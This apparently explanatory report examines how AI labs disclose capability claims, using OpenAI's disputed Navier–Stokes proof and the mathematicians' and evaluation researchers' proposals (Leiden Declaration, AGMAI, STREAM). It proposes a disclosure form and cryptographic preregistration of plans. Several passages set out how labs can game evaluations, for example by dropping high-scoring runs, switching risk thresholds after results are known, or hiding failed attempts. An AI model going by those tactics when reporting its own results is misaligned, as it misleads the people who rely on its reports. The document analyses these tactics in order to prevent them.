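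The parties also disagree about what OpenAI offered in private talks. OpenAI says it believed the two men had also solved Navier–Stokes and offered a joint announcement recognising their priority. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on its Navier–Stokes result, and that Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge, who works for a competitor. Process records wouldn't resolve this dispute, but an agreed rule on credit might have prevented it.

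### Which records would answer which question

OpenAI says it offered to show Alpöge and Buckmaster all of its prompts, so it evidently kept them. By early December it had apparently not published the full set, the agents' logs or any audit of the training data. These records would test different parts of its account:

| Question | OpenAI's position | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rumour steer OpenAI towards a force? | It gave agents all four statements | Dated prompts and the number of agents on each statement over time |
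| Did the method come from published papers? | Agents could read a stored copy of the internet | Logs of what they read and wrote |
| Did staff or agents see the unpublished drafts? | No | Records of access to user data, checked by an outsider |
| Did the drafts enter the training data? | Unlikely, but it can't rule this out | Account settings, data cutoffs and a search of the data for each model version |
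| How often does the system solve such problems? | No figure | A list of every problem, with its result, token count and reason for stopping |

An outside auditor who searched the training data and found no trace of the drafts, including reworded passages, could largely dismiss the suspicion. Finding the drafts would show that the model could have learned from them, but not that it needed them. To test that, OpenAI would have to train another model without the drafts and repeat the whole effort, and even then a different outcome might be due to chance.

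The logs would be easier to examine. Nobody could read all 4.9 million messages the agents sent, but an auditor could search for the first one that proposed a construction like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. The auditor could then check whether the idea came from a published paper, the agents' own Euler proof or a prompt that OpenAI's staff had written.

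## Standards proposed by mathematicians and by evaluation researchers

No rule required OpenAI to publish the records that could settle the Navier–Stokes dispute, or specified what an account of such a proof should contain. In 2025 and 2026, mathematicians proposed rules for proofs found with AI, and researchers who design and study AI tests proposed rules for the results that labs publish with their models. Labs are not required to follow any of these proposals.

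### The Leiden Declaration: disclosure by authors

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of June 2026 grew out of a conference at Leiden University the previous September. About 60 people attended, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians. A working group of 16 then wrote the text, which more than 2,600 people have signed. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* listed disclosing the use of AI among the declaration's most important prescriptions.

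The working group recommends that mathematicians add a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" to their papers, covering language models, proof assistants such as Lean, and other mathematical software. The group expects the section's form to evolve and wants professional organisations to help journals develop guidelines. For now, an author could comply by naming the tools she used, such as Claude and Lean, without reporting failed attempts.

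Journals could enforce such a rule by rejecting papers that lack the section, as medical editors did with unregistered trials, but they have no control over results that labs announce on their own websites. The working group complained about results announced in press releases and blog posts without the information scientists need to evaluate them. It wants mathematical societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, and governments to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

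The group asked less of the companies themselves. It acknowledged that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, and called on collaborations between mathematicians and industry to follow the same standards as everyone else. The Declaration therefore influences labs mainly through the mathematicians who work with them. That influence may have some effect, since both OpenAI and Anthropic employ mathematicians who presumably care what their former colleagues think of them.

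### Woit's proposal: an account of how AI found the proof

On 9 September, the day after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Peter Woit of Columbia University suggested a stricter rule. In *A Modest Proposal* (2026), he argued that mathematicians who use AI agents should follow a norm from experimental science and publish their methods along with their results. For Navier–Stokes, he wanted OpenAI to document which agents and training data it had used, what prompts it had given the agents, and when.

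Woit gave several reasons: other mathematicians could adopt the same methods, the records would help settle who had an idea first, and journals could treat a proof that came from typing "solve problem X" differently from one that rested on a person's insight.

His request for training data goes further than anything in the other mathematicians' proposals. A lab is very unlikely to publish all of a model's training text, so somebody would have to search it on outsiders' behalf, as in the dispute over Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts. The prompts and dates would be much easier to provide. Woit originally complained that announcements like OpenAI's came with no information about how the labs got their results. He later added a link to the company's account, which gave dates and described how the agents had worked.

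### Does a checked proof need a history?

Some readers of Woit's blog doubted that a lab owed anyone this information. One commenter, George, expected OpenAI to reply that Lean had verified the proof, so there was nothing left to explain. He asked whether someone who finds a counterexample that everyone can check must say how they found it. Another, Andrew, pointed out that a proof a computer can verify is already more reproducible than most mathematics.

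They are right that nobody should reject a checked proof because its history is missing. Woit replied to Andrew that reproducibility wasn't his concern, and that mathematicians needed the explanation to understand the new tools and decide how to respond to them. Forecasters need it too, because Lean can verify a proof but not a lab's claim about what its system can do.

The objection also assumes that somebody has checked the proof. Most of the problems in OpenAI's October release came without complete Lean proofs, and the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). If nobody has formalised a proof, the number of failures is evidence about whether it is correct.

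Suppose a model writes a correct proof for 300 problems and a wrong one for every other problem it tries. The lab then runs a filter that passes all the correct proofs and 1% of the wrong ones:

| Problems tried | Correct proofs | Wrong proofs | Wrong proofs that pass | Share of published proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 100 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 4,000 | 300 | 3,700 | 37 | 11% |

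Both cases produce the same number of correct published proofs, but a referee should be far more suspicious in the second. Real filters can be much worse, as Aletheia's was in the sweep of Erdős problems. A model can also decline to answer when it is stuck, which would reduce errors. Either way, a reader who knows only that a lab has published 300 proofs can't tell how much checking they need.

### Are human authors held to a lower standard?

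The other complaint was about fairness. Andrew joked that a human author's account of a discovery might be that they thought hard for years and then had a new idea while putting the bins out. In the same discussion, Michael Bussmann asked why mathematicians should demand more of a language model than of each other. He added that papers in experimental science rarely contain enough detail for non-specialists to repeat the work. Few people can spend $10 million on computing to repeat a proof, just as hardly anyone could rebuild the Large Hadron Collider to check its results.

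Mathematicians expect human authors to understand their argument, check it themselves and take responsibility for it. Authors also usually give talks on important papers and answer colleagues' questions, so other specialists normally learn a good deal about where the ideas came from. If a lab publishes a proof that none of its staff understands, nobody can answer those questions, and the prompts and logs are a partial substitute for their answers.

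Labs also present their theorems as evidence of what their models can do, whereas a mathematician who proves a theorem usually isn't advertising a product. If she sold a method for solving open problems, her customers would want to know how often it failed, so it seems fair to ask labs how often their models fail.

Bussmann's point about repeatability suggests that Woit's comparison with experiments has limits. Another commenter noted that outsiders can't rerun an experiment on a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are secret. Even with the weights, a second run might turn out differently by chance. The stronger reasons for disclosure are that readers could estimate costs and success rates and see who deserves credit, all without repeating the run.

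### The Fields Medallists' letter

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a letter saying that AI companies' push to use mathematical problems as a benchmark was harming the subject (reproduced in Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They wrote that a famous problem is valuable mainly for the understanding people gain while solving it, and that companies were rushing to announce solutions without a proper write-up or references to earlier work.

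By 18 September the letter had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The page also includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who predicted that the medallists' objections would not age well. Nguyen agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but noted that the classification of finite simple groups was already too long for any one person to absorb fully. He wrote that it might take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's proof, and that this need not be a defect.

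The medallists didn't propose a disclosure rule. A lab could fix the rushed papers and missing citations they complained about and still not disclose how many problems it had tried. Tao wrote that they had lacked time for the kind of consultation that preceded the Leiden Declaration. The letter's main practical effect so far may be that it led OpenAI to ask mathematicians for advice.

### The advisory group's demands

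OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to create an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members and offers recommendations to any AI company whose models are likely to matter for mathematics, but it has no power over what the companies do. Its members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' letter, and Timothy Gowers, who had published his reasons for not signing it.

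In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that the group's members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from confidentiality requirements. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical support. Hairer wrote the piece partly to counter rumours that the group was not independent of OpenAI.

AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A "clear plurality" of respondents supported them, which could mean fewer than half. OpenAI's October release, a week later, gives an early indication of which recommendations a lab will accept.

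| What the group asks of a lab | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Declined |
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas, even if the model found them independently | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary mathematical paper | Promised better exposition in future releases |
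| Use a repository that no lab controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations |
| For each result, publish the model's name, prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | Published prompts and reasoning for ten proofs and an average for compute, and did not name the model |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state clearly which are unfinished | Published complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems |
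| For a large release, explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones it failed to solve | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Pay for mathematicians to study the results, with outside nonprofits deciding who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

In *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, a Spanish review of the statement, Alonso (2026) writes that the group also calls for fair access to the technology, so that researchers aren't divided by who has the best models.

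OpenAI accepted the group's request for a count of problems, even though the figure was unflattering. The group also wanted prompts and costs for each result, but OpenAI's announcement gave only an average for compute. Timing may partly explain this. A lab can count the problems in a batch afterwards, but it can't easily document 372 of them separately in one week if it hadn't planned to.

OpenAI and the mathematicians disagree about closed models. OpenAI argued that it needs to test its internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists, and said it was working towards releasing the model that had produced the results. The mathematicians would prefer that it release the model first. TechSpot reported that some of them question whether they can build on the findings without access to the model.

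### Loopholes in the advisory group's rules

The group's demand for a count of failures is the most important one for judging a model's abilities, but its wording leaves labs a lot of freedom. It applies when a lab releases "many" results at once, with no number specified. It covers problems "of comparable difficulty", and the lab would have to judge which problems those are. A lab could decide that every problem its model failed on was harder than the ones it solved, and the failures themselves would be some evidence for this. First Proof's organisers avoided this by asking mathematicians to rate the problems before the test.

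The group also asks for the number of unsolved problems, but not the number of failed runs. A lab that tried each of 12 problems 500 times and solved ten would report two failures. The estimated cost, which the group asks for separately, could reveal the extra runs, but only if it covers every run on a problem and not just the successful one. The statement doesn't specify whether it should.

The group makes a larger exemption for results that a person understands. If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, the group asks only for the traditional steps of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. It asks for prompts, costs and failures when the people who prompted the model don't understand the proof. This is sensible for mathematicians, since the group's main worry is theorems that nobody can explain. But a lab could have one of its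 own mathematicians study the proof for a month and then publish it without any of those details. A forecaster would need the missing figures just as much, because the mathematician's understanding wouldn't show how often the system works.

Nobody has the job of checking whether a lab complies. Mathematicians may have some leverage, though one commenter on Woit's post thought they had none, because even a boycott by every academic would barely reduce the labs' revenue. OpenAI went to the mathematicians for advice, and its October release met several demands that its August release would have failed. The company evidently values their approval somewhat, but not enough to stop using closed models.

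### STREAM: reporting tests of dangerous abilities

Labs also test whether their models could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon, and usually publish the results in a model report. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting such tests in chemistry and biology. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and cite CONSORT as one of their templates.

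Labs want a new theorem to look impressive, but they have the opposite incentive on a test of weapons knowledge, where a low score makes a model easier to release. The nearest medical parallel is the reporting of side effects. McCaslin and colleagues mention Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat a test is meant to measure, how the lab built and graded the test, how it elicited the model's best performance, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the conclusions. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Some criteria apply only to tests with human graders, and others only to tests with automatic ones. All the information must be in the model report itself, so that readers don't have to collect it from several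 places.

Several criteria would have helped with the benchmark disputes over o3 and Llama 4. A lab must say whether the version it tested is identical to the one it released. If it tested only a different version, it gets the full point only if it estimates how much the two differ in ability. It must describe its scaffold and say whether it picked the best of several answers. A full description includes the limit on tokens or time. The lab must also justify its choice of summary figure, such as an average or a maximum.

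McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting which version of a model was tested because the effect of safeguards on its scores is hard to guess. On two tests in the model report for OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without, so readers cannot assume that safeguards always lower a score.

### One criterion in detail

One STREAM criterion is whether a lab states what evidence would have changed its conclusion about a model's risk. If the lab has placed the model in its medium-risk category, it earns half a point by describing the results that would have put the model in a higher one. For the full point, it must also state whether it recorded this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

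To illustrate, McCaslin and colleagues imagine a lab that sends its rule to the British and American governments' AI institutes before testing begins. The lab will move the model to a higher risk category if it meets at least three of these five conditions:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more chemistry and biology benchmarks.
- It raises the performance of novices by at least 30 percentage points.
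- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- It causes a major increase in the threat in four or more scenarios that the lab tests internally.
- More than half of a panel of experts think it needs stronger safeguards.

Suppose the model beats the experts on two benchmarks, helps novices by 31 points and worries 55% of the panel, but narrowly misses the other two conditions. It has met three of the five, so the lab has to move it up. If the lab had not written the conditions down beforehand, it could set the novice threshold at 35 points after seeing the results and announce that the model had met only two. Readers could not detect this. It is outcome switching in favor of a safety claim, and the remedy, as in drug trials, is to record the conditions before the results are known.

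The lab may still change its interpretation if something unexpected comes up, provided it discloses the change. The option of using a third party also helps, because publishing an exact threshold or test might reveal dangerous information or alert competitors to an unreleased model. Medical registers have no equivalent for most trials, since they exist mainly so that anyone can read them.

However, the criterion requires a lab to state only *whether* it preregistered its interpretation, so, read literally, it gives full credit to a lab that admits it recorded nothing in advance. McCaslin and colleagues favour preregistration, arguing that it would stop labs from changing their standards after seeing the results. But they designed STREAM to measure how well a lab reports its tests. They warn that a report can meet the standard even if the tests are badly flawed, so a high score shouldn't reassure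 anyone about a model's safety.

The rule on repeated runs has a similar gap. Labs must give a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs behind the published statistics. If a lab ran a test 20 times and dropped the ten highest scores, it could truthfully report that its average came from ten runs. To meet another criterion, a lab has to report results under different conditions, such as weaker safeguards or extra tools, or state that it didn't try any. McCaslin and colleagues hope this will discourage cherry-picking, but a lab still doesn't have to list the runs it threw away.

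### Checking claims when the evidence is sensitive

STREAM lets a lab withhold hazardous details from the public if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. A 2026 position paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require controlled disclosure where public release would be unsafe. This rule would mostly affect researchers seeking academic publication, because labs can publish model reports without a conference's approval.

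Practice is still far from these standards. The 2026 audit *From Claim to Check* found that only 21% of 61 claims (about 13) were directly verifiable. The sample is small, so even if it were random, the true share among similar claims could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. The figure measures how much readers have to take on trust, not how often anyone misleads them, since a claim that outsiders can't verify may still be true.

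McCaslin and colleagues note that some labs' model reports claim a score above the human average without defining which humans, while others use an altered version of a published benchmark without clearly explaining the changes. Commercial deadlines probably contribute to these omissions, since some safety teams have had only days or hours to consider results before a release. Under STREAM's criterion on this, a lab gets full credit for stating roughly how long its team had.

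### What the proposals leave uncovered

| Proposal | Who should disclose | How compliance is checked | Count of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Authors of mathematical papers | By journals and reviewers, if they adopt the rule | Not required |
| Woit | Anyone who proves a result with AI agents | No procedure | Not required |
| Fields Medallists' letter | No specific duty | No procedure | Not required |
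| AGMAI | Labs that publish proofs their staff don't understand | No procedure | Failed problems, for large releases |
| STREAM | Labs that report chemical and biological tests | Anyone can score the report, and a third party can vouch for secret details | Only the runs behind the published figures |

The mathematicians' rules cover discoveries and STREAM covers one kind of test in a model report, but many capability claims fall outside both. The disputed scores for o3 and Llama 4 were benchmark results in product announcements, and Anthropic's compiler was a demonstration of software engineering. No proposal in the table would have required the companies to say how many versions, settings or projects they had tried.

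Only the advisory group asks labs to report how many problems they failed to solve, and no proposal includes reporting every failed attempt. The group's rule applies only to large releases, so OpenAI's announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof could have complied without stating how many other problems its agents had tried and failed to solve.

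## What the cases have in common: a disclosure standard item by item

A standard for capability claims should cover what labs have left out. The table compares what readers could learn from ten announcements and tests. "Partly" means the lab or tester gave some information but omitted something a reader would need. A dash means the item doesn't apply or was never in question.

| Case | Problems tried | Attempts | Compute | Human help | Failures | Prior work and data access |
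|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath, run by OpenAI | Partly | No | No | — | Yes | Partly |
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, run by ARC Prize | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 4 on LMArena | — | No | — | — | No | — |
| First Proof, first round: OpenAI | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | — |
| First Proof, first round: DeepMind | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | — |
| First Proof, second round, run by the organisers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
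| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| FrontierMath Erdős, run by Epoch AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| OpenAI's 372 problems, October 2026 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

In three of the ten cases, outsiders ran the tests and reported nearly everything. In the other seven, no lab gave a complete count of attempts or a complete figure for compute. Readers could see all the failures only when someone outside the lab had chosen the problems, because a missing answer on a known list is obvious. A lab that picks its own problems can let readers see all its failures only by publishing the list.

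Some ratings are judgement calls. For example, the August release gets a "No" for failures because Noam Brown said that other attempts had failed but did not name them or say how many there were.

### Nine items to publish with a claim

Each of the nine items below addresses an omission or dispute in one of the cases and has a rough counterpart in drug trials. A lab would publish them all on the day it makes the claim.

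| Item | Minimum disclosure | Case that shows the need | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim and measure of success | The result in one sentence, who or what judged it, and whether the lab chose the measure in advance | o3's two FrontierMath scores | Primary outcome |
| Choice of problems | The full list, the rule behind it and the date the lab fixed it | OpenAI's "selection" of ten results | Rules on who may enter a trial |
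| Attempts per problem | The number of runs on every problem and the rule for stopping | The Erdős–Sós proof, found in one of three attempts | Number of outcomes tested |
| Compute | Tokens and cost for the successful runs, for all runs on the solved problems and for the whole effort | OpenAI's estimate of $200 per result | Dose |
| Model version and scaffold | The version, tools and settings, and whether the public can use them | Llama 4 Maverick | The product that patients will receive |
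| Human assistance | Every prompt, hint, correction and selection, in order | OpenAI's First Proof entries | Other care that patients received |
| Failed runs | The outcome for each unsolved problem and a random sample of failed transcripts | The roughly 3,600 problems without results in October | Unpublished trials |
| Prior work and data access | What the system could consult, which earlier ideas the result uses, and any access to test answers or other people's drafts | The ball-packing proof | Citations of earlier trials, funding statement |
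| Deviations from the plan | Each change, with its date, reason and effect on the result | Epoch's budget error with Astra | Disclosed changes to the protocol |

Attempts are the hardest item to define. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort could count as one attempt or as 10,000, since the agents worked in groups and exchanged messages. A workable rule would count each run as one attempt if it has no access to the work of any other run. The lab would separately report the number of agents in each attempt. If staff feed the results of one run into another, the two would count as a single attempt and the lab would add up their compute.

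The lab should report all three costs, because each is accurate and a company would prefer to report the lowest. It should give each in tokens as well as dollars, because dollar estimates can change, as they did for o3.

The model may also change during the work, a problem that medical checklists already address. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), an extension of CONSORT for medical AI added 14 items, including the version of the algorithm and the policy on updating it. SPIRIT-AI, a companion checklist for trial plans, requires researchers to state beforehand how they will handle updates. OpenAI switched to further-trained versions of its model during both First Proof and the Navier–Stokes effort, so a plan for either would have needed a rule for updates.

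Along with a count of failed runs, the lab should publish a random sample of their transcripts, like the sample of failures that DeepMind's team studied. Someone outside the lab should pick the run numbers for that sample, because the lab could otherwise choose the failures that reflect best on the model.

### The form, filled in

Here is how a fictional lab might fill out the form after its model solved some open problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

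| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim and measure of success | The model proved or disproved 12 of 150 open conjectures. We chose the measure in advance: Lean accepts the proof, and an outside mathematician confirms that the formal statement matches the original. |
| Choice of problems | Every combinatorics problem that a public website listed as open on 1 June. We removed none. |
| Attempts per problem | Up to four, stopping at the first accepted proof. Seven problems fell on the first attempt, three on the second, one on the third and one on the fourth. The other 138 had four attempts each. Total: 572. |
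| Compute | Successful runs: $3,000. All runs on the 12 solved problems: $6,200. Whole effort: $227,000, or 11.35 billion tokens at $20 per million. |
| Model version and scaffold | Internal model, version of 28 May, not on sale. Scaffold attached. Our public model solved five of the same 150 under the same limits. |
| Human assistance | One prompt for all problems (attached). No messages after the start. Staff edited the written versions of three proofs, and the changes are attached. |
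| Failed runs | Results for all 138 unsolved problems attached, with 30 failed transcripts that the outside mathematician drew at random. |
| Prior work and data access | No internet access. Two specialists searched the literature and found that four of the proofs adapt published arguments, which we cite. |
| Deviations from the plan | We gave problem 31 a fifth attempt after seeing a nearly complete proof. It succeeded at a cost of $380. We exclude it from the 12 and from the totals above. |

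The lab could have announced 12 solutions at $250 each. With the form, a reader can work out that the whole effort cost about $18,900 per solution, or 76 times as much.

The breakdown by attempt is also useful because it helps a reader judge whether a retry is worth the money, which the total number of attempts doesn't. First attempts solved 4.7% of the problems, while later attempts succeeded only 1.2% of the time. If each failed run cost $400 and each successful one $250, a solution cost about $8,400 on first attempts and about $33,600 on later ones. A mathematician with a problem of this kind should probably pay for one attempt and think hard before paying for a second.

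### Registering a plan without revealing it

A lab can't prove with a form it fills in afterwards that it chose its measure or its problems beforehand. To prove that, it has to register a plan in advance, but competitors could then use a public register to see what it was working on. That concern is reasonable, since a mere rumour prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort.

A cryptographic hash, the kind of code that Alpöge and Buckmaster published for their unreleased solution file, solves most of this problem. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The lab would proceed as follows:

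1. It writes a dated file containing the list of problems, the model version, the limits on attempts and compute, and the measure of success.
2. It adds a long random number to the file and computes the hash.
3. It publishes the hash, which reveals nothing about the plan.
4. After the work, it publishes the file. Anyone can compute the hash again, and if the two codes match, the lab hasn't altered the plan.

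The random number stops competitors from guessing the hashed plan. Without it, they could write out a likely plan for each of a thousand famous problems, hash them all in under a second and look for a match.

On its own, this procedure has a serious loophole. A lab could register 100 plans, each for a single problem, solve four of the problems and open only those four plans. Readers would see four successful plans, each dated in advance, when the true success rate was 4%. The same trick works for benchmarks if a lab registers 20 plans that each name a different primary outcome and opens only the one that turned out well.

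To close the loophole, a third party such as a university or a mathematical society could keep a numbered log. Each hash would receive the next number and a date for opening the plan, perhaps 12 months later. Everyone could see that entry 37 existed even while its contents were secret. The third party would also hold a locked copy of each plan and the means to open it, so it could publish the plan at the deadline without the lab's cooperation. Nobody would have to threaten a fine, as they do for overdue trial results. If the lab had reported no result by then, readers would count the plan as a failure.

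The log's keeper might delete an entry to please a lab. Including the previous entry's hash in each new entry would prevent this, because removing or changing an entry would break the chain of hashes from that point on.

A harder problem is that a lab could find a proof before registering its plan to look for one, then announce a success. A drug trial is difficult to hide because it takes years and involves hospitals and patients, but a model can solve a problem overnight on the lab's own computers. The hash would prove when the lab filed the plan, but not when it made the first attempt. Only an outsider with access to the lab's computing records could check that, unless outsiders supplied the problems after the lab had fixed its method, much as First Proof's organisers did.

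### Chance discoveries

Some valuable results come from unplanned work, such as the new bound from Anthropic's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Labs should not suppress such a result just because no plan mentioned it.

Labs should label these results exploratory, as medical researchers do with outcomes they didn't choose in advance. A lab would still fill in the rest of the form, including the cost of the project that led to the result. But it shouldn't calculate a success rate from the result or use it to rank its model against a competitor's. To claim a general ability, the lab should test the model on new problems.

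A lab could avoid registration by calling everything exploratory. That would still be honest, and readers would know how much weight to give the announcement.

Plans can also allow for some improvisation. OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes once the Euler result made that problem look promising. It could have registered a rule beforehand, such as "after 50 hours, move most agents to the problem with the most progress", along with how it would measure progress. Some drug trial protocols include a similar rule for dropping the less promising doses partway through.

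### Trade secrets and dangerous findings

Labs may object that the form exposes trade secrets, which is a fair worry about prompts and scaffolds, since competitors could copy them, and perhaps about compute, which might reveal how expensive a new model is to run. It is a weak reason to withhold the number of problems or attempts. OpenAI has already published the number of problems for one release and a token count for another.

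California's AI transparency law has a useful rule for information that must stay secret. A developer may remove trade secrets from the documents it has to publish (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme, with three tiers of disclosure for papers that claim a model is safe enough. By default, authors publish everything needed to repeat the test. If that would be dangerous, they show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary. If that isn't feasible either, they must explain why and limit the claim to what the remaining evidence supports.

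The same tiers could apply to capability claims, but confidential review suits some items better than others. A reviewer can read a private transcript and confirm that nobody gave the model a hint. But if a forecaster needs to know the cost per solution, a reviewer's assurance that the lab recorded it doesn't help. For quantities like this, the lab could publish a range, such as $10,000 to $30,000, and the reviewer could confirm that the true figure falls within it.

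Dangerous findings are harder to handle. AI companies have recently discovered weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and messages secure. A complete form would specify which systems a model had attacked, by what method and at what cost, which could help criminals. Even knowing that a weakness exists could help them, so opening a log entry automatically might do harm.

The log's keeper could postpone opening such an entry while engineers fix the weakness, just as security researchers commonly delay disclosing software flaws. In the meantime, the lab could publish the number of systems it had attacked without naming them. But some cryptographic methods take years to replace, and the public would have to rely on official assurances throughout. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes one such assurance, from December 2026, that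 the recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." That may well be right, but outsiders can't check it.

A confidential panel could check, but its capacity would be small. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a panel of five to seven academics and government AI institute staff, which would handle at most five papers per conference cycle in a pilot. They concede that few people are qualified and that some of those have ties to the labs. They would also exclude anyone who had worked with a paper's authors in the previous five years, which would shrink the pool further.

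If a lab can't show its evidence even to a panel, the third tier seems right. The lab could say it was helping a government with a security problem but couldn't use the episode to advertise its model.

### Cost and box-ticking

Most of the form would cost little to complete if the lab's software recorded every run. The expensive items are those that need experts, such as searching for earlier work or judging proofs that Lean hasn't checked. That expense is small for a company that spends millions of dollars on a single proof. A university team with a modest grant could reasonably submit a shorter form with the list of problems, the number of attempts and the total compute, from which readers can calculate the most important rates.

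The form could also become a routine that nobody checks. NeurIPS had a similar problem in 2026. So many submissions appeared to break its rule on AI-written papers that the organisers found they couldn't rely on authors' declarations and began to audit how authors had used AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that outside audits of AI companies could also become "a checkbox exercise".

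Spot checks would make false entries riskier. Suppose a lab leaves 5% of its runs out of the log. An auditor picks 60 runs at random from the lab's computing records and looks for each one in the log. The chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

The auditor has to start from the computing records, because reading the log won't reveal runs that were left out of it. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the information auditors should see. A lab could still defeat the check by falsifying both the log and the computing records, but that would involve more people and be much more clearly dishonest than omitting some failures.

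Human assistance is harder to audit this way, because computing records don't show a conversation in which a mathematician suggests an idea to the colleague who writes the prompts. Auditors could interview staff, but readers would still partly have to trust the lab on this item.

### Who could require disclosure

The medical registers that worked best controlled something researchers wanted. Outsiders control several things that labs want, including publication, leaderboard places, investment and permission to operate, but the existing rules on these barely cover capability claims.

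Academic conferences have begun to require disclosure of AI use. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they must disclose any substantive use and submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. The organisers also suggest that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph. Another conference, FAccT, banned AI-generated text in 2026. For 2027 it will allow such text if authors disclose it, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026).

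STOC doesn't ask for the number of attempts, the compute or the failed runs when it explains its rules. It could easily add them to the suggested paragraph. The rule would then apply to any lab employee who submitted a paper, but not to claims on a company's website. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that labs will accept a conference's conditions because peer review gives their work a legitimacy that corporate publication doesn't. The mathematical announcements of 2026 are evidence against this, since OpenAI got worldwide attention for proofs it published itself. The proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues also exempts plain benchmark scores unless authors use them to argue that a model is safe.

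Benchmark hosts have more direct power over scores. ARC Prize decides which results appear on its leaderboard, and LMArena tightened its policies after the Llama 4 dispute. A host could refuse to list a model until the lab disclosed the model's version and settings and the number of variants it tested privately. But a lab can still advertise its own score on any benchmark whose questions it has, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Hosts may also hesitate to offend the companies that fund them or give them early access to models.

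American securities law could apply to an ordinary boast about mathematics. It forbids companies, whether public or private, to mislead investors about anything important enough to affect their decisions. But in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that leaving something out doesn't break the main antifraud rule unless the omission makes a statement misleading. "Our model solved ten open problems" is true whether the lab tried 12 or 400, but "Our model solves open problems for $200 each" might be a misleading half-truth if the lab had spent $10,000 per solution. An investor who sued would also have to show that the company had acted knowingly or recklessly.

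California's law covers a narrower set of claims. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the largest ones must also be truthful about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A lab could break this law by knowingly understating its model's ability to help make a biological weapon, but not by exaggerating the model's ability to prove theorems. The required reports contain summaries of tests for catastrophic risk but no count of attempts.

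Lawmakers also weakened the bill before passing it. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. According to a separate Assembly analysis, they exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the state's attorney general.

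Companies that sign the EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* agree to keep documentation on their models up to date and to give relevant information to businesses that build on the models, and to the EU's AI Office if it asks, but not to the public. The European Commission's powers to demand information and access to models were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Officials might therefore learn far more than outsiders about how a lab tested a model, but they have little reason to ask how many conjectures the model failed to prove.

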